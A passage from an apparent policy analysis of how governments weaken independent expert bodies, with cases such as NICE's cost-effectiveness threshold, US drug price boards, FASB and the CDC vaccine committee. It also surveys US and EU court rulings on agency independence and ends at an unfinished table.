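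NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in perfect health is one QALY, and a year in worse health is a fraction of one. Suppose a new cancer drug gives patients one more year of life than the current treatment, at a quality of life of 0.8, and costs £24,000 more. It adds 0.8 QALYs, so each extra QALY costs £24,000 ÷ 0.8, or £30,000.

For two decades the threshold was a range from £20,000 to £30,000. DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026) explains that a medicine's cost per QALY should be below the lower figure for NICE to recommend it for routine use. Between the two figures, NICE also considers factors such as how uncertain the evidence is and how innovative the drug is. Above the upper figure, the medicine does not count as cost-effective. The new range is £25,000 to £35,000, though medicines for ultra-rare diseases have a much higher threshold. The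 table shows how the change affects the cancer drug at different prices.

| Extra cost per patient | Cost per QALY | Under the old range | Under the new range |
|---|---|---|---|
| £14,000 | £17,500 | Normally approved | Normally approved |
| £18,000 | £22,500 | Depends on other factors | Normally approved |
| £26,000 | £32,500 | Normally rejected | Depends on other factors |
| £30,000 | £37,500 | Normally rejected | Normally rejected |

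The drug can now cost up to £28,000 extra per patient and still have a chance of being recommended, up from £24,000. NICE will now recommend some medicines it would have rejected, but companies can also charge more for medicines they would otherwise have sold for less. NICE was already recommending 91 percent of the medicines it evaluated, around 70 a year, and expected the new range to add only three to five a year (NICE, 2025). Much of the extra money may therefore go into higher prices.

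The government gave NICE no explicit threshold when it opened in 1999. NICE itself adopted the old range in 2004, and the range reflected its committees' past decisions. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), only NICE's board could change the range, and only on grounds connected with health and social care.

The government wanted to change it for the sake of trade. On December 1, 2025, the government announced a deal with the United States under which British medicines would enter the US without tariffs. In return, Britain agreed to raise the net prices the NHS pays for new medicines by 25 percent, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*. The zero tariff is to last at least three years and covers exports worth at least £5 billion a year, according to the UK government's *NHS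 patients and British businesses to benefit from historic changes* (2026).

NICE announced the new range on the same day as the deal, although ministers did not yet have the power to impose it. Eight days later, the government opened a five-week consultation on whether to give itself that power. It did not estimate the costs or benefits in its impact assessment, arguing that they would arise only when the power was used. This is a weak excuse, because ministers had already announced how they would use it.

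The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) breaks down the 203 responses to the consultation. None of the three multiple-choice questions asked whether ministers should have the power at all. One asked whether the power should be limited to the standard threshold, and 57 percent disagreed. That figure is close to useless because it combines opposite views. Many of those who disagreed opposed any ministerial power, while many businesses wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. The written answers to this question are clearer, with 40 percent raising concerns about political interference. Separately, 76 percent opposed letting NICE skip its usual consultation when ministers change the threshold.

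The government went ahead with both proposals but limited the power so that it covers only NICE's evaluations of medicines and other technologies. Ministers signed the regulations on March 2, 2026, the day before they published their response to the consultation.

The regulations did not need Parliament's approval and were to stay in force unless one of its chambers voted to reject them by April 27. The timeline in the UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) shows that two committees criticized them. One said the government had not explained them well enough, and the other said they made "unusual or unexpected use" of the law on which they relied. Members of both chambers proposed motions to reject the regulations, but the motions lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on April 29. Ministers had taken power from an expert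 body through a procedure in which measures stand unless overridden, the same device that was meant to protect IPAB's proposals from politicians.

The government mainly argued that the threshold is "a matter of public policy". It determines how much of the health budget goes to new medicines, and ministers may want to consider things that NICE cannot, such as investment and economic growth. This argument has some support in Paul Tucker's proposed tests for independent agencies, under which experts should not make big choices about who gains and who loses. Samantha Roberts, then NICE's chief executive, agreed that the government should decide how much to spend on health. *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, by the health economics research group OHE, also accepts that ministers should arguably set the figure, but it asks whether any evidence supported the new range and notes that the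 plan does not specify how ministers would get evidence for the next change.

The threshold is partly a factual question, because money spent on a medicine is not available for other uses, and researchers can estimate how much health the NHS gives up. An article from Bangor University (2026) puts the cost of the deal at around £3 billion and cites University of York research suggesting that the same sum would produce 618,000 QALYs if spent on preventing illness, about three times as many as if spent on treatment alone. That implies treatment costs roughly £15,000 per QALY. If so, a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY takes away about two years of healthy life elsewhere for every one it adds. Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, similarly says that spending on new branded medicines does half as much good as extending existing services.

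Whether patients as a whole lose depends on where the money comes from. An analysis in *The BMJ*, summarized by BMJ Group, estimates that the deal will divert £45 billion from other NHS care by 2036 and lead to 229,000 deaths, or about one for every £200,000 diverted, unless the government provides extra funding. The estimate covers the whole deal, including smaller rebates from drug companies to the NHS, not just the threshold. A critique of the analysis, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, points out that the result is at least as uncertain as this kind of ratio, which researchers dispute. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that the government also rejects such calculations and describes the deal as an investment that takes no essential funding from frontline services.

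The government has refused to publish its own assessment of the deal, though doing so could help settle the argument. It has said only that the deal will cost about £1 billion over the current spending period. In September 2026 the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, to investigate. Two campaign groups had already asked a court to review the regulations, and in June they were waiting to hear whether the case could proceed, according to Just Treatment's *Resist Trump’s NHS attack* (2026).

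The new range has been in use since March 31, and NICE had approved two cancer medicines under it by the time the two governments agreed the deal's full text. In September it approved Enhertu for a type of breast cancer after a two-year delay. The drug industry's British trade body estimated in November that 15,000 patients a year could benefit (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). A later government will find it hard to lower the threshold again, because the patients who benefit are easier to identify than those who wait longer for an operation because the money was spent elsewhere.

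NICE still judges each medicine independently, but it no longer decides whether to make further increases. Its current chief executive, Jonathan Benger, has warned that these would bring diminishing returns.

### Limiting or closing price boards

Several US states have created prescription drug affordability boards. Boards in four states can set an upper payment limit, according to Kumar's *Colorado was the first state to cap a drug’s price* (2026). AJMC's *Understanding the Potential Risks of Prescription Drug Affordability Boards* (2026) defines this limit as the maximum that certain payers may reimburse for a drug.

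Colorado created its board in 2021 and in the fall of 2025 became the first state to cap a drug's price. The board chose Enbrel, Amgen's arthritis injection, whose list price had risen by more than 1,500 percent since 1998. It capped the price at $600 for a weekly dose, or about $31,000 a year. Insurers had been paying $53,000 a year, according to Denver7's *Judge suspends Colorado's price cap on prescription drug Embrel*, so the cap would have cut the price by about two-fifths from January 1, 2027.

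Amgen first sued before the board had set a cap, but a judge dismissed the case because the company could not yet show that the board had harmed it. The doctor who challenged IPAB had lost for much the same reason. After the board set the cap, Amgen sued again, arguing that the cap conflicted with federal patent law and interfered with trade between states. On July 1, 2026, Judge Daniel Domenico blocked the cap while the case continues because he thought Amgen was likely to win its patent argument. A patent rewards invention by letting its owner charge a high price for a limited time, and in his view Colorado was interfering with that reward. He suggested that the state could subsidize the drug or negotiate a lower price instead.

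Colorado Politics' *Colorado board permits state to appeal injunction against arthritis drug price cap* (2026) reports that the board voted on July 24 to let the state's attorney general appeal the injunction. A drug company, rather than Colorado's politicians, has taken power from the board, at least for now, with the help of a federal court. The board capped one drug in its first five years, and that cap cannot take effect while the injunction stands. The board was considering a second cap, on Cosentyx, but the patent argument could be used against a limit on almost any drug still under patent, and those are often the most expensive. The trial judge's ruling does not bind courts in other states, but it gives manufacturers there an obvious argument to try.

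The industry also objects on practical grounds. A payment limit applies to what insurers and other buyers pay and does not directly control what the manufacturer charges. If the manufacturer does not lower its price, a pharmacy could pay more for the drug than it gets back and might stop stocking it. In October 2026, AJMC reported on a commentary from the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group funded by drug companies, that warned of risks to patients, pharmacies and providers. The boards had too little experience with caps for anyone to test these predictions properly. AJMC also noted that states were moving toward payment limits at different speeds and that many legal questions remained.

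New Hampshire's prescription drug affordability board could not cap prices, but the legislature still abolished it. A bill to repeal the board passed a House committee by 9 votes to 7 in February 2025. In March, the full House voted 207 to 167 against setting the bill aside, as the docket in the New Hampshire General Court's *repealing the prescription drug affordability board* (2025) shows, but the bill then went to the finance committee and never became law. Legislators instead put the repeal into the state budget, which Governor Kelly Ayotte signed on June 27, according to *2025 Prescription Drugs* (2025) by New Futures, an advocacy group that wanted to keep the board.

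New Hampshire's drug price board ended in much the same way as IPAB. Each survived a separate repeal bill before legislators abolished it in a budget act. A legislator who wanted to save either board would have had to vote against a whole budget. *Amid Budget Woe, New Hampshire Shutters Drug Price Board* (Payne, 2025) reports that the state was short of money and that its legislature was going against the trend in other states. The shortage may have been a reason to close the board or just a convenient opportunity to do so.

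### Cutting money and mandate

Even a body without binding powers can provoke this kind of reaction. Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 to study which treatments work. The agency also convened expert panels to write guidelines for doctors. Nobody had to follow them, but insurers could cite them as a reason not to pay for a treatment.

In December 1994 the agency published a guideline on acute low back pain, advising that most patients would recover within about a month, that long bed rest did not help, and that few needed surgery. A research team funded by the agency had also found little good evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae. These conclusions threatened the income of back surgeons and of the companies that made the screws and plates they used.

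The surgeons' professional society attacked the research, and one surgeon founded a group that lobbied Congress to end the agency's funding. A company that made screws for spinal fusion tried and failed to get a court to block the guideline's publication. Republicans had just won control of Congress and were looking for programs to cut, and some in the House tried to eliminate the agency's budget.

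The agency survived, with about a fifth less money for 1996. It stopped writing guidelines and began paying outside centers to review the evidence, leaving medical societies and others to write recommendations based on it. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping "policy" from its title.

It is hard to know how much of this was due to the agency's work on back pain. Many Republicans associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health reform and might have cut it anyway. But the surgeons gave them doctors who would testify that the agency did bad work, and the agency seems to have understood that writing guidelines had got it into trouble. Its budget recovered within a few years and then grew well past its old level, but it did not go back to writing its own guidelines.

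Congress designed the next body of this type more carefully. The 2010 health law, which also created IPAB, set up the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an independent nonprofit that pays for studies comparing treatments. The law gave PCORI dedicated funding so that opponents could not easily cut its budget every year. In exchange, it barred PCORI from developing or using a cost-per-QALY threshold to establish which care is cost-effective or recommended. The law also bars Medicare from using such a threshold to decide what to cover.

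American law therefore bars these two bodies from using the number that British ministers wanted to control. The most serious argument for the ban is that QALYs put disabled people at a disadvantage. If a person's quality of life is rated at 0.5, a treatment that gives her an extra year adds half a QALY, while the same year adds a full QALY for someone in perfect health. A strict threshold would therefore make it harder to justify keeping her alive. Defenders of QALYs reply that committees can make allowances for this, and that refusing to compare costs and benefits openly does not make the budget bigger. Drug and device makers also benefit from the ban, because it removes a reason to reject an expensive product.

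PCORI has mostly stayed away from questions of value for money. In 2019 Congress renewed its funding for ten years and allowed it to collect more information about the costs patients face, but kept the ban on thresholds. The institute has secure funding but much less influence over prices than NICE.

### Threatening to legislate

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is a private body that writes the accounting rules for American companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has the legal authority to set these rules itself but treats the board's standards as binding on public companies. Since 2002 those companies have had to pay a fee that funds the board, so Congress does not control its budget.

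The dispute was over how banks should value assets in a financial crisis. The board's rules required banks to report many of their investments at the price they could get in an orderly market. By late 2008 very few people wanted to buy mortgage-backed securities. Banks complained that the few sales were fire sales, and that using those prices forced them to report losses that might never happen. Reported losses reduced their capital, which could force them to sell more assets and push prices down further. Many investors answered that the losses were real and that they wanted to know about them. An SEC study ordered by Congress concluded in December 2008 that the rule had not played a meaningful role in that year's bank failures, and advised against suspending the rule.

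On March 12, 2009, a House subcommittee questioned Robert Herz, chairman of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). The subcommittee's chairman, Pennsylvania Democrat Paul Kanjorski, warned that Congress would act if the accountants did not, and members of both parties pressed Herz to say how soon he could change the rules. Two members had already introduced a bill to put a new federal board in charge of accounting standards. Herz said he could have something ready in about three weeks. FASB published its proposals five days later, allowed about two weeks for comment, and voted on April 2, three weeks after the hearing.

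The changes gave banks more freedom to use their own estimates when a market was not working normally. They also changed how banks reported losses on bonds they did not plan to sell. Suppose a bank bought a bond for $100 and its market price fell to $60, but the bank expected to lose only $10 from missed payments. Under the old rule, if the bank judged the fall to be more than temporary, it had to subtract $40 from its profits. Under the new rule, it subtracted $10 and reported the other $30 separately. For most such bonds, that $30 did not reduce the capital that counted toward regulators' requirements. Two of the board's five members voted against the change to loss reporting.

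The changes may have been sensible. Some accountants thought the old rules were unclear about markets with hardly any buyers. Bank shares were already recovering by the time of the vote, but the government was also testing banks' finances and promising them support that spring, so it is hard to say how much the accounting changes helped. The episode looks like surrender because a board that usually takes months or years to change a rule did it in 21 days, while legislators told it what result they wanted.

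Congress never even voted on overriding the board. This roughly fits Lohmann's model of central banks, which predicts that a threatened body will give up enough to make an override unnecessary. The board also had reason to expect the same treatment again. In 2010 it proposed making banks report most of their loans at market value as well, then dropped the idea the following year after heavy opposition. Political pressure was only one possible reason, because many investors disliked the plan too.

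### Replacing the members

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on who should get which vaccines. It has more power than its name suggests. Once the CDC adopts its recommendations, most private insurers have to cover the vaccines without charging patients. The committee also decides which vaccines the government will buy under a program that serves about half of American children.

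On June 9, 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He argued that it had too many conflicts of interest and that only a "clean sweep" would restore public trust. No single recommendation caused the dismissals. Medical societies objected that members already had to disclose their interests and stay out of votes that affected them. Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican doctor whose vote had helped confirm Kennedy, had told the Senate that Kennedy would keep the committee's recommendations.

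The Biden administration had appointed all of the members, and Kennedy's department also justified the dismissals by saying that the Trump administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. Staggered terms are meant to delay a new administration's majority in this way. But the members had no protection against being fired, so their fixed terms protected them only as long as the secretary chose to respect them. Later that month, in *Kennedy v. Braidwood*, the Supreme Court confirmed that the secretary can also remove members of the task force that advises on medical screening.

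Two days after the dismissals, Kennedy named eight replacements, several of whom had criticized vaccines or the response to Covid-19. One withdrew before the first meeting, and Kennedy later added others. In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby. If the mother had tested negative for the virus, it advised parents to decide with a doctor. The following month, the CDC went from recommending that all children be vaccinated against 17 diseases to recommending it for 11, without a vote by the committee.

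The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, Brian Murphy, suspended the appointments of 13 of the new members, the new committee's votes and the January changes to the childhood schedule. He found that the government had probably broken a federal law that requires a fair balance of members on advisory committees. By his count, at most six of the 15 people then on the committee had meaningful experience with vaccines. The ruling was preliminary, and the government said it expected a higher court to overturn it, but the committee had to call off that week's meeting.

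The ruling shows that a law about how to choose members can protect a body even when nothing stops a politician from firing them. But this protection is slow, and the old members did not get their seats back. The order came nine months after the dismissals, and by then several states and medical societies had started publishing their own vaccine recommendations.

### Speed, visibility and reversibility

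| Tool | Time taken | Who could see it | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over NICE's threshold | Four months from announcement to use | Specialists, industry and campaigners | A new direction from ministers, at some risk to the US deal |
| Closing New Hampshire's price board | Under six months from first bill to repeal | Anyone reading the state budget closely | A new law |
| Cutting AHCPR's money | More than a year | Mostly Congress, doctors and researchers | A bigger budget, though the guidelines did not return |
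| Threatening FASB | Three weeks | Anyone watching the hearing, but there was no vote to record | A vote by the board, if it dares |
| Replacing the vaccine committee | Two days to name new members | Almost everybody | New appointments or a court order |

The quickest methods did not require a new law. Kennedy acted on his own authority, while the House subcommittee only had to be believed. British ministers had to make regulations, but these stayed in force unless Parliament objected. IPAB was better protected than most of these bodies in several respects, which may be partly why its opponents had to repeal it.

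Publicity did little to stop politicians, and the vaccine committee was dismissed despite front-page coverage. Publicity may matter more afterward, because medical groups knew at once what they had lost and could sue the secretary. It is harder to organize against a change in a technical threshold. When the British government consulted on one such change, which could move billions of pounds, it wrote to a mailing list of 1,450 people and organizations and got 203 replies.

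Formally reversible changes can also be hard to undo in practice. Congress restored AHCPR's funding, but the agency had learned to avoid guidelines. A future health secretary could appoint a new vaccine committee in a day, but it would take longer to persuade parents that its advice would not change with the next election. Ministers could return NICE's threshold to £20,000–£30,000 with a single direction, but they would then have to explain to patients why the NHS was rejecting drugs it would have paid for a month earlier, and to exporters why they might face American tariffs again.

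## How much independence does the law allow?

US law now allows much less independence than it did when Congress designed IPAB. Until June 29, 2026, Congress could create a commission with binding powers and stop the president from firing its members over a disagreement. On that day the Supreme Court ended this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), with reasoning that covers most similar agencies, but kept it for the Federal Reserve.

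### The rule that lasted 91 years

In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, which polices unfair business practices. The law let a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such reason. Humphrey died soon afterward, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the executor. It reasoned that the FTC filled in the details of laws for Congress and assisted the courts, and so did not use any of the president's executive power. Congress later created dozens of commissions with similar protection.

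In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglecting their duties. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court sided with Trump and overruled that decision by six votes to three.

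Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. He reasoned that a president needs subordinates to carry out the laws, and that voters can hold him responsible for what they do only if he can fire them. The Constitution does not mention removing officials except by impeachment, so Roberts relied heavily on history. In 1789 the First Congress debated who could dismiss the heads of the first government departments, and James Madison's side won by arguing that the president already had this power. The Supreme Court took the same view in 1926, when it upheld President Wilson's firing of a postmaster in Portland, Oregon.

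The FTC writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies in its own hearings, and sues companies in federal court, where it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025. Roberts classed all of these as executive powers. In his view, any agency that carries out Congress's instructions against private parties is using executive power, a definition that covers most bodies that set binding prices or standards.

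Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old rule for 90 years. The majority answered that protecting an agency from the president does not free it from politics, and often makes it more obedient to Congress. This is partly true. In 2009 a House subcommittee got the accounting standards board to rewrite its rules in three weeks, though no president could fire the board's members. But presidential control won't make an agency any less political.

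Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued in dissent that because the Constitution is silent on the matter, it is left to Congress and the president, who have created such commissions together for well over a century. She thought some of the country's earliest agencies had been partly independent too, including the Sinking Fund Commission, which managed the national debt and had the chief justice as a member. Roberts replied that most of its members were cabinet secretaries, whom the president could fire at any time. Sotomayor also objected that the majority cared only about accountability to the president, when continuity and impartiality matter too. Presidents already had plenty of influence over the FTC, since they chose its chair, shaped its budget and could fire a commissioner who did the job badly.

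Roberts warned that if Congress needed only a reasonable ground for protecting officials, it could remove the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department from the president's control. Sotomayor pointed out that Congress had done nothing of the kind in the 90 years when *Humphrey's Executor* was the law.

Her most practical objection was that an agency's other protections depend on its members' protection from being fired. No more than three of the FTC's five members may come from one party, but a president can get around that limit by firing everybody from the other party. When the Supreme Court ruled, the FTC had two members left.

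### What Congress can still do

When the Supreme Court strikes down a removal rule, it usually leaves the rest of the agency's law in place. The FTC therefore keeps all its powers, but the president now controls how it uses them. This worried Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority but doubted that Congress would have given independent agencies so much power if it had known presidents would end up with it. It is harder for Congress to take the power back than to grant it, because a president can veto the attempt.

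Congress can still make it harder for an agency to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It can require Senate approval of an agency's leaders, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority of votes. Suppose a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needs four votes to act. At least one opposition member must then agree to every decision. The president can fire both opposition members, but then the commission can do nothing until the Senate confirms replacements. Such rules help the opposition block an agency, but they can't force it to make the necessary but unpopular decisions that Congress created IPAB to make.

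Congress also cannot give one of its chambers the power to override an agency. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the "legislative veto", which let Congress cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. Congress had written nearly 300 such vetoes into law over 50 years, and Roberts cited the case to show that a practice can be both common and unconstitutional. Congress therefore can't give itself an easy way to override an expert body's decisions, beyond fast-track rules for passing an ordinary law.

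IPAB's members probably could not have kept their protection from firing under the *Slaughter* ruling. The board's recommendations to Congress would have changed what Medicare paid without Congress's approval, which would have weakened any argument that its role was only advisory. A president who disliked the board's draft could have fired every member, and the job would have passed to his health secretary. MedPAC is much safer because it only gives advice, and Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work.

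The ruling leaves unclear how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials from dismissal, which matters because an expert body depends on its analysts as well as its leaders. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University quoted in the ABA Journal, called the majority's language "exceptionally broad" and noted that it made no exception for civil service protections. Older Supreme Court decisions still allow Congress to protect some of these officials, but the Congressional Research Service thinks *Slaughter* may have cast doubt on them.

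### Why the Federal Reserve is different

Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, reached the Supreme Court at the same time. In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused her of mortgage fraud, and Trump announced he was removing her for cause. No president had tried to fire a governor since Congress created the Fed in 1913.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the administration did not dispute that Congress could protect Fed governors, but argued that only the president could decide what counted as cause for firing one, and that no court could review his decision. Five Supreme Court justices rejected this argument because it would have let a president fire a governor for almost any reason.

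Roberts, again writing for the majority, set a "substantial threshold" for cause. Whether an allegation meets it depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's job. Judges should ask whether the charge shows that she is unfit or is just a way to get a more agreeable replacement. She must also get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. Trump's social media post, which said "Cook must resign, now!!!" and linked to a news article, did not meet these requirements.

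Only Justice Clarence Thomas argued that protecting Fed governors was unconstitutional. Roberts defended the protection by tracing the Fed back to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Private stockholders chose most of the banks' directors, and the president appointed only 5 of the Second Bank's 25. Roberts took this as evidence that the founders wanted to keep politicians away from monetary policy.

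Thomas replied that the early banks did not officially set monetary policy or regulate other banks, and that the Fed's designers had copied Germany's central bank instead. The majority thought it was enough for the Fed to follow the same principle as the early banks. But if that principle is what matters, it is hard to see why it should protect only monetary policy, as Sotomayor pointed out in *Slaughter*. There is decent evidence that independent central banks keep inflation lower, which seems a better reason for treating them differently. Under *Slaughter*, though, Congress can't protect other agencies just because it has good evidence that independence would help.

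The Fed is the only exception so far. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may look for similar precedents from the founding era when they consider other agencies. A regulator of medicines or nuclear power would struggle to find one. Congress may not be able to get around this by giving the Fed new jobs, because the Supreme Court declined in a footnote to endorse giving the Fed regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

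The justices did not decide whether Trump had good cause to fire Cook, and they left him free to try again. In October 2026 he formed a three-member committee to investigate her, and the committee scheduled a closed hearing for December 14, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). Cook's lawyers say she described both her properties correctly. The UnPopulist's *Trump Convenes a Handpicked Panel to Manufacture a Case Against Fed Governor* reported that one member, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett, had already said there was cause to fire her.

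Trump has also complained that Cook is "an automatic no vote" on lowering interest rates, which could help her argue that the mortgage charge is a pretext. If judges accept this kind of hearing as fair, Cook's right to respond will give her little protection, and whether she keeps her job will depend on how strictly they define cause.

### A panel that kept its power by being less independent

A year earlier, the Supreme Court had upheld the binding power of another expert body, the US Preventive Services Task Force, because a politician could control it. The task force, whose advice on mammograms caused an uproar in 2009, has 16 volunteer members who grade screening tests and other preventive care. Under the 2010 health law, most private insurers must cover anything graded A or B at no charge to patients.

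Braidwood Management, a Texas company whose owner objected on religious grounds to covering drugs that prevent HIV, sued over how the task force's members were appointed. The Constitution requires the president to nominate "principal officers", the most senior officials, and the Senate to confirm them. The head of a department can appoint "inferior officers", who work under another official's supervision. No president had nominated the members, but Braidwood argued that they were principal officers because nobody supervised them. The statute seemed to support this, since it required the members and their recommendations to be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure.

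In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), six Supreme Court justices ruled against Braidwood Management, a company that had challenged how members of the US Preventive Services Task Force were appointed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the health secretary could fire the members at will, and could review and block their recommendations before insurers had to follow them. He read "independent" to mean that members should use their own judgment, not that the secretary had to accept it. He concluded that the members were inferior officers whom the secretary could appoint.

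Patients kept their free coverage, but the task force lost its best legal argument for resisting political control. If its members had been independent, they could not have held this power without Senate confirmation. After *Slaughter*, confirmation would not have made them independent either, because the president could probably have fired them at will. Within two weeks of the *Braidwood* ruling, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s health department called off the task force's July meeting.

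### How much guidance must Congress give?

The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to give some instructions even to an agency that the president fully controls. But the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking an "intelligible principle" in only two cases, both in 1935.

The justices had a chance to make the test stricter in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which they decided on the same day as *Braidwood*. Phone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charge every quarter, and by 2025 it exceeded a third of the companies' revenue from interstate and international calls. Consumers' Research, a conservative advocacy group, argued that this was a tax and that Congress should have capped it. The Court upheld the system 6–3. Kagan wrote that Congress did not have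 to set a numerical limit, because it had specified whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it should support, and had let the FCC raise only enough money to do that.

IPAB would very likely have passed this test, because its savings formula and list of prohibitions were more precise than the FCC's instructions. The Arizona surgeon's lawsuit against the board ended without a ruling on the question.

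The doctrine could still become stricter. In *Slaughter*, Gorsuch urged his colleagues to enforce it more seriously because presidents now control so many delegated powers. Courts already require clear statutory wording before they let an agency use an extraordinary power, a rule the Supreme Court applied to climate regulation in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Congress would be unwise to rely on a vague mandate if it wants a body to make very expensive decisions.

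### Private bodies need a public supervisor

Courts are more suspicious when Congress gives power to a private body, whose members may be regulating their own competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Congress then let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this system in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940). A private body can therefore help make binding rules if a government agency makes the final decision.

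This rule also came up in *Consumers' Research*, because the FCC relied on a private company's financial forecasts to set its charge. The Court allowed this because the FCC made the decision itself. Justice Jackson went further and doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule for private bodies.

Lower courts have disagreed about how much control a government agency needs over a private rule-maker. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write safety and anti-doping rules for horseracing, and the FTC could reject only rules that conflicted with the law. A federal appeals court struck this down in 2022, so Congress gave the FTC the power to change the rules as it saw fit. In 2024 the same court accepted the revised rulemaking system but held that the authority had too much freedom in enforcing the rules. Two other appeals courts had upheld the system. In June 2025 the Supreme Court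 threw out the 2024 decision and told the appeals court to reconsider it in light of *Consumers' Research*.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has much more at stake in this argument. It is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government agency's supervision. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to it. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it can change them and overturn FINRA's punishments.

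Critics argue that FINRA is unconstitutional whether judges treat it as private or public. If it is private, it has too much government power, because it decides whom to investigate and punish, and the SEC usually reviews a case only afterward. If it is part of the government, its leaders hold office unlawfully, because no president or department head appointed them and the president cannot fire them. *Slaughter* strengthens the second argument by treating the enforcement of federal law against private parties as executive power.

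FINRA's defenders reply that the government neither created it nor chooses its directors, so its leaders are not government officers. They compare it to the coal boards, which could propose prices but not impose them. Federal appeals courts accepted this kind of reasoning for decades, because the SEC could review the rules and the punishments.

Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, has had the most success against FINRA. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered its expulsion for mistreating customers, partly by charging them a $5,000 monthly account fee. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of ignoring an order to stop and began a faster process that could have expelled it before the SEC reviewed the case. Alpine sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this faster expulsion was probably unconstitutional. FINRA could continue its case but could not expel Alpine until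 the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

The court refused Alpine's request to halt the proceedings altogether, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal. That left FINRA with nearly all its powers. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a government agency must review a punishment that could destroy a business before it takes effect.

*Slaughter* also lets the president fire SEC commissioners at will. Congress never explicitly protected them from being fired, but Gorsuch noted that they had been independent in practice. Because the SEC supervises FINRA, the president now has more influence over FINRA's rules, though he still cannot fire its directors or cut its budget. Apart from the Fed, supervised private bodies may now be the American regulators best insulated from political control that can still have binding powers. They are also unusually exposed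 to capture, because the firms they regulate pay for them and elect some of their board members.

### The European approach

The European Central Bank has stronger legal protection than the Fed. The European Union's treaties forbid the bank to take instructions from governments or other EU institutions, and changing those treaties requires the agreement of every member country. Members of the bank's executive board are limited to one eight-year term. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove them, at the request of the bank's own governing bodies.

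The Court of Justice can also protect the heads of national central banks. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from doing his job while it investigated him for bribery. The court annulled the ban the next year because Latvia had not given it enough evidence of serious misconduct. As in Cook's case, the judges accepted that a government could remove a central banker for wrongdoing but did not treat its accusation alone as sufficient grounds.

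Other EU agencies have less freedom because of a case brought by Meroni, an Italian steel company. In the 1950s, the authority in charge of Europe's coal and steel market let two private bodies calculate the charges steelmakers paid to help fund scrap metal imports. The Court of Justice ruled in 1958 that the authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers that it could supervise. The authority could not delegate wide discretion to make economic policy, because the treaty had given that responsibility to particular institutions.

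Judges have since applied this "Meroni doctrine" less strictly. In 2014 the Court of Justice upheld the EU securities regulator's emergency power to ban short selling (betting that prices will fall). The regulator had some discretion, but the law set detailed conditions for using it. Often, though, EU agencies draft technical standards and the European Commission adopts them, much as FINRA writes rules for the SEC to approve.

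An EU agency can be fairly independent if its discretion is narrow. A US agency can have very wide discretion, but usually only if the president can fire its leaders.

### What each legal form allows in the United States

| Legal form | What it can have | What it cannot have |
|---|---|---|
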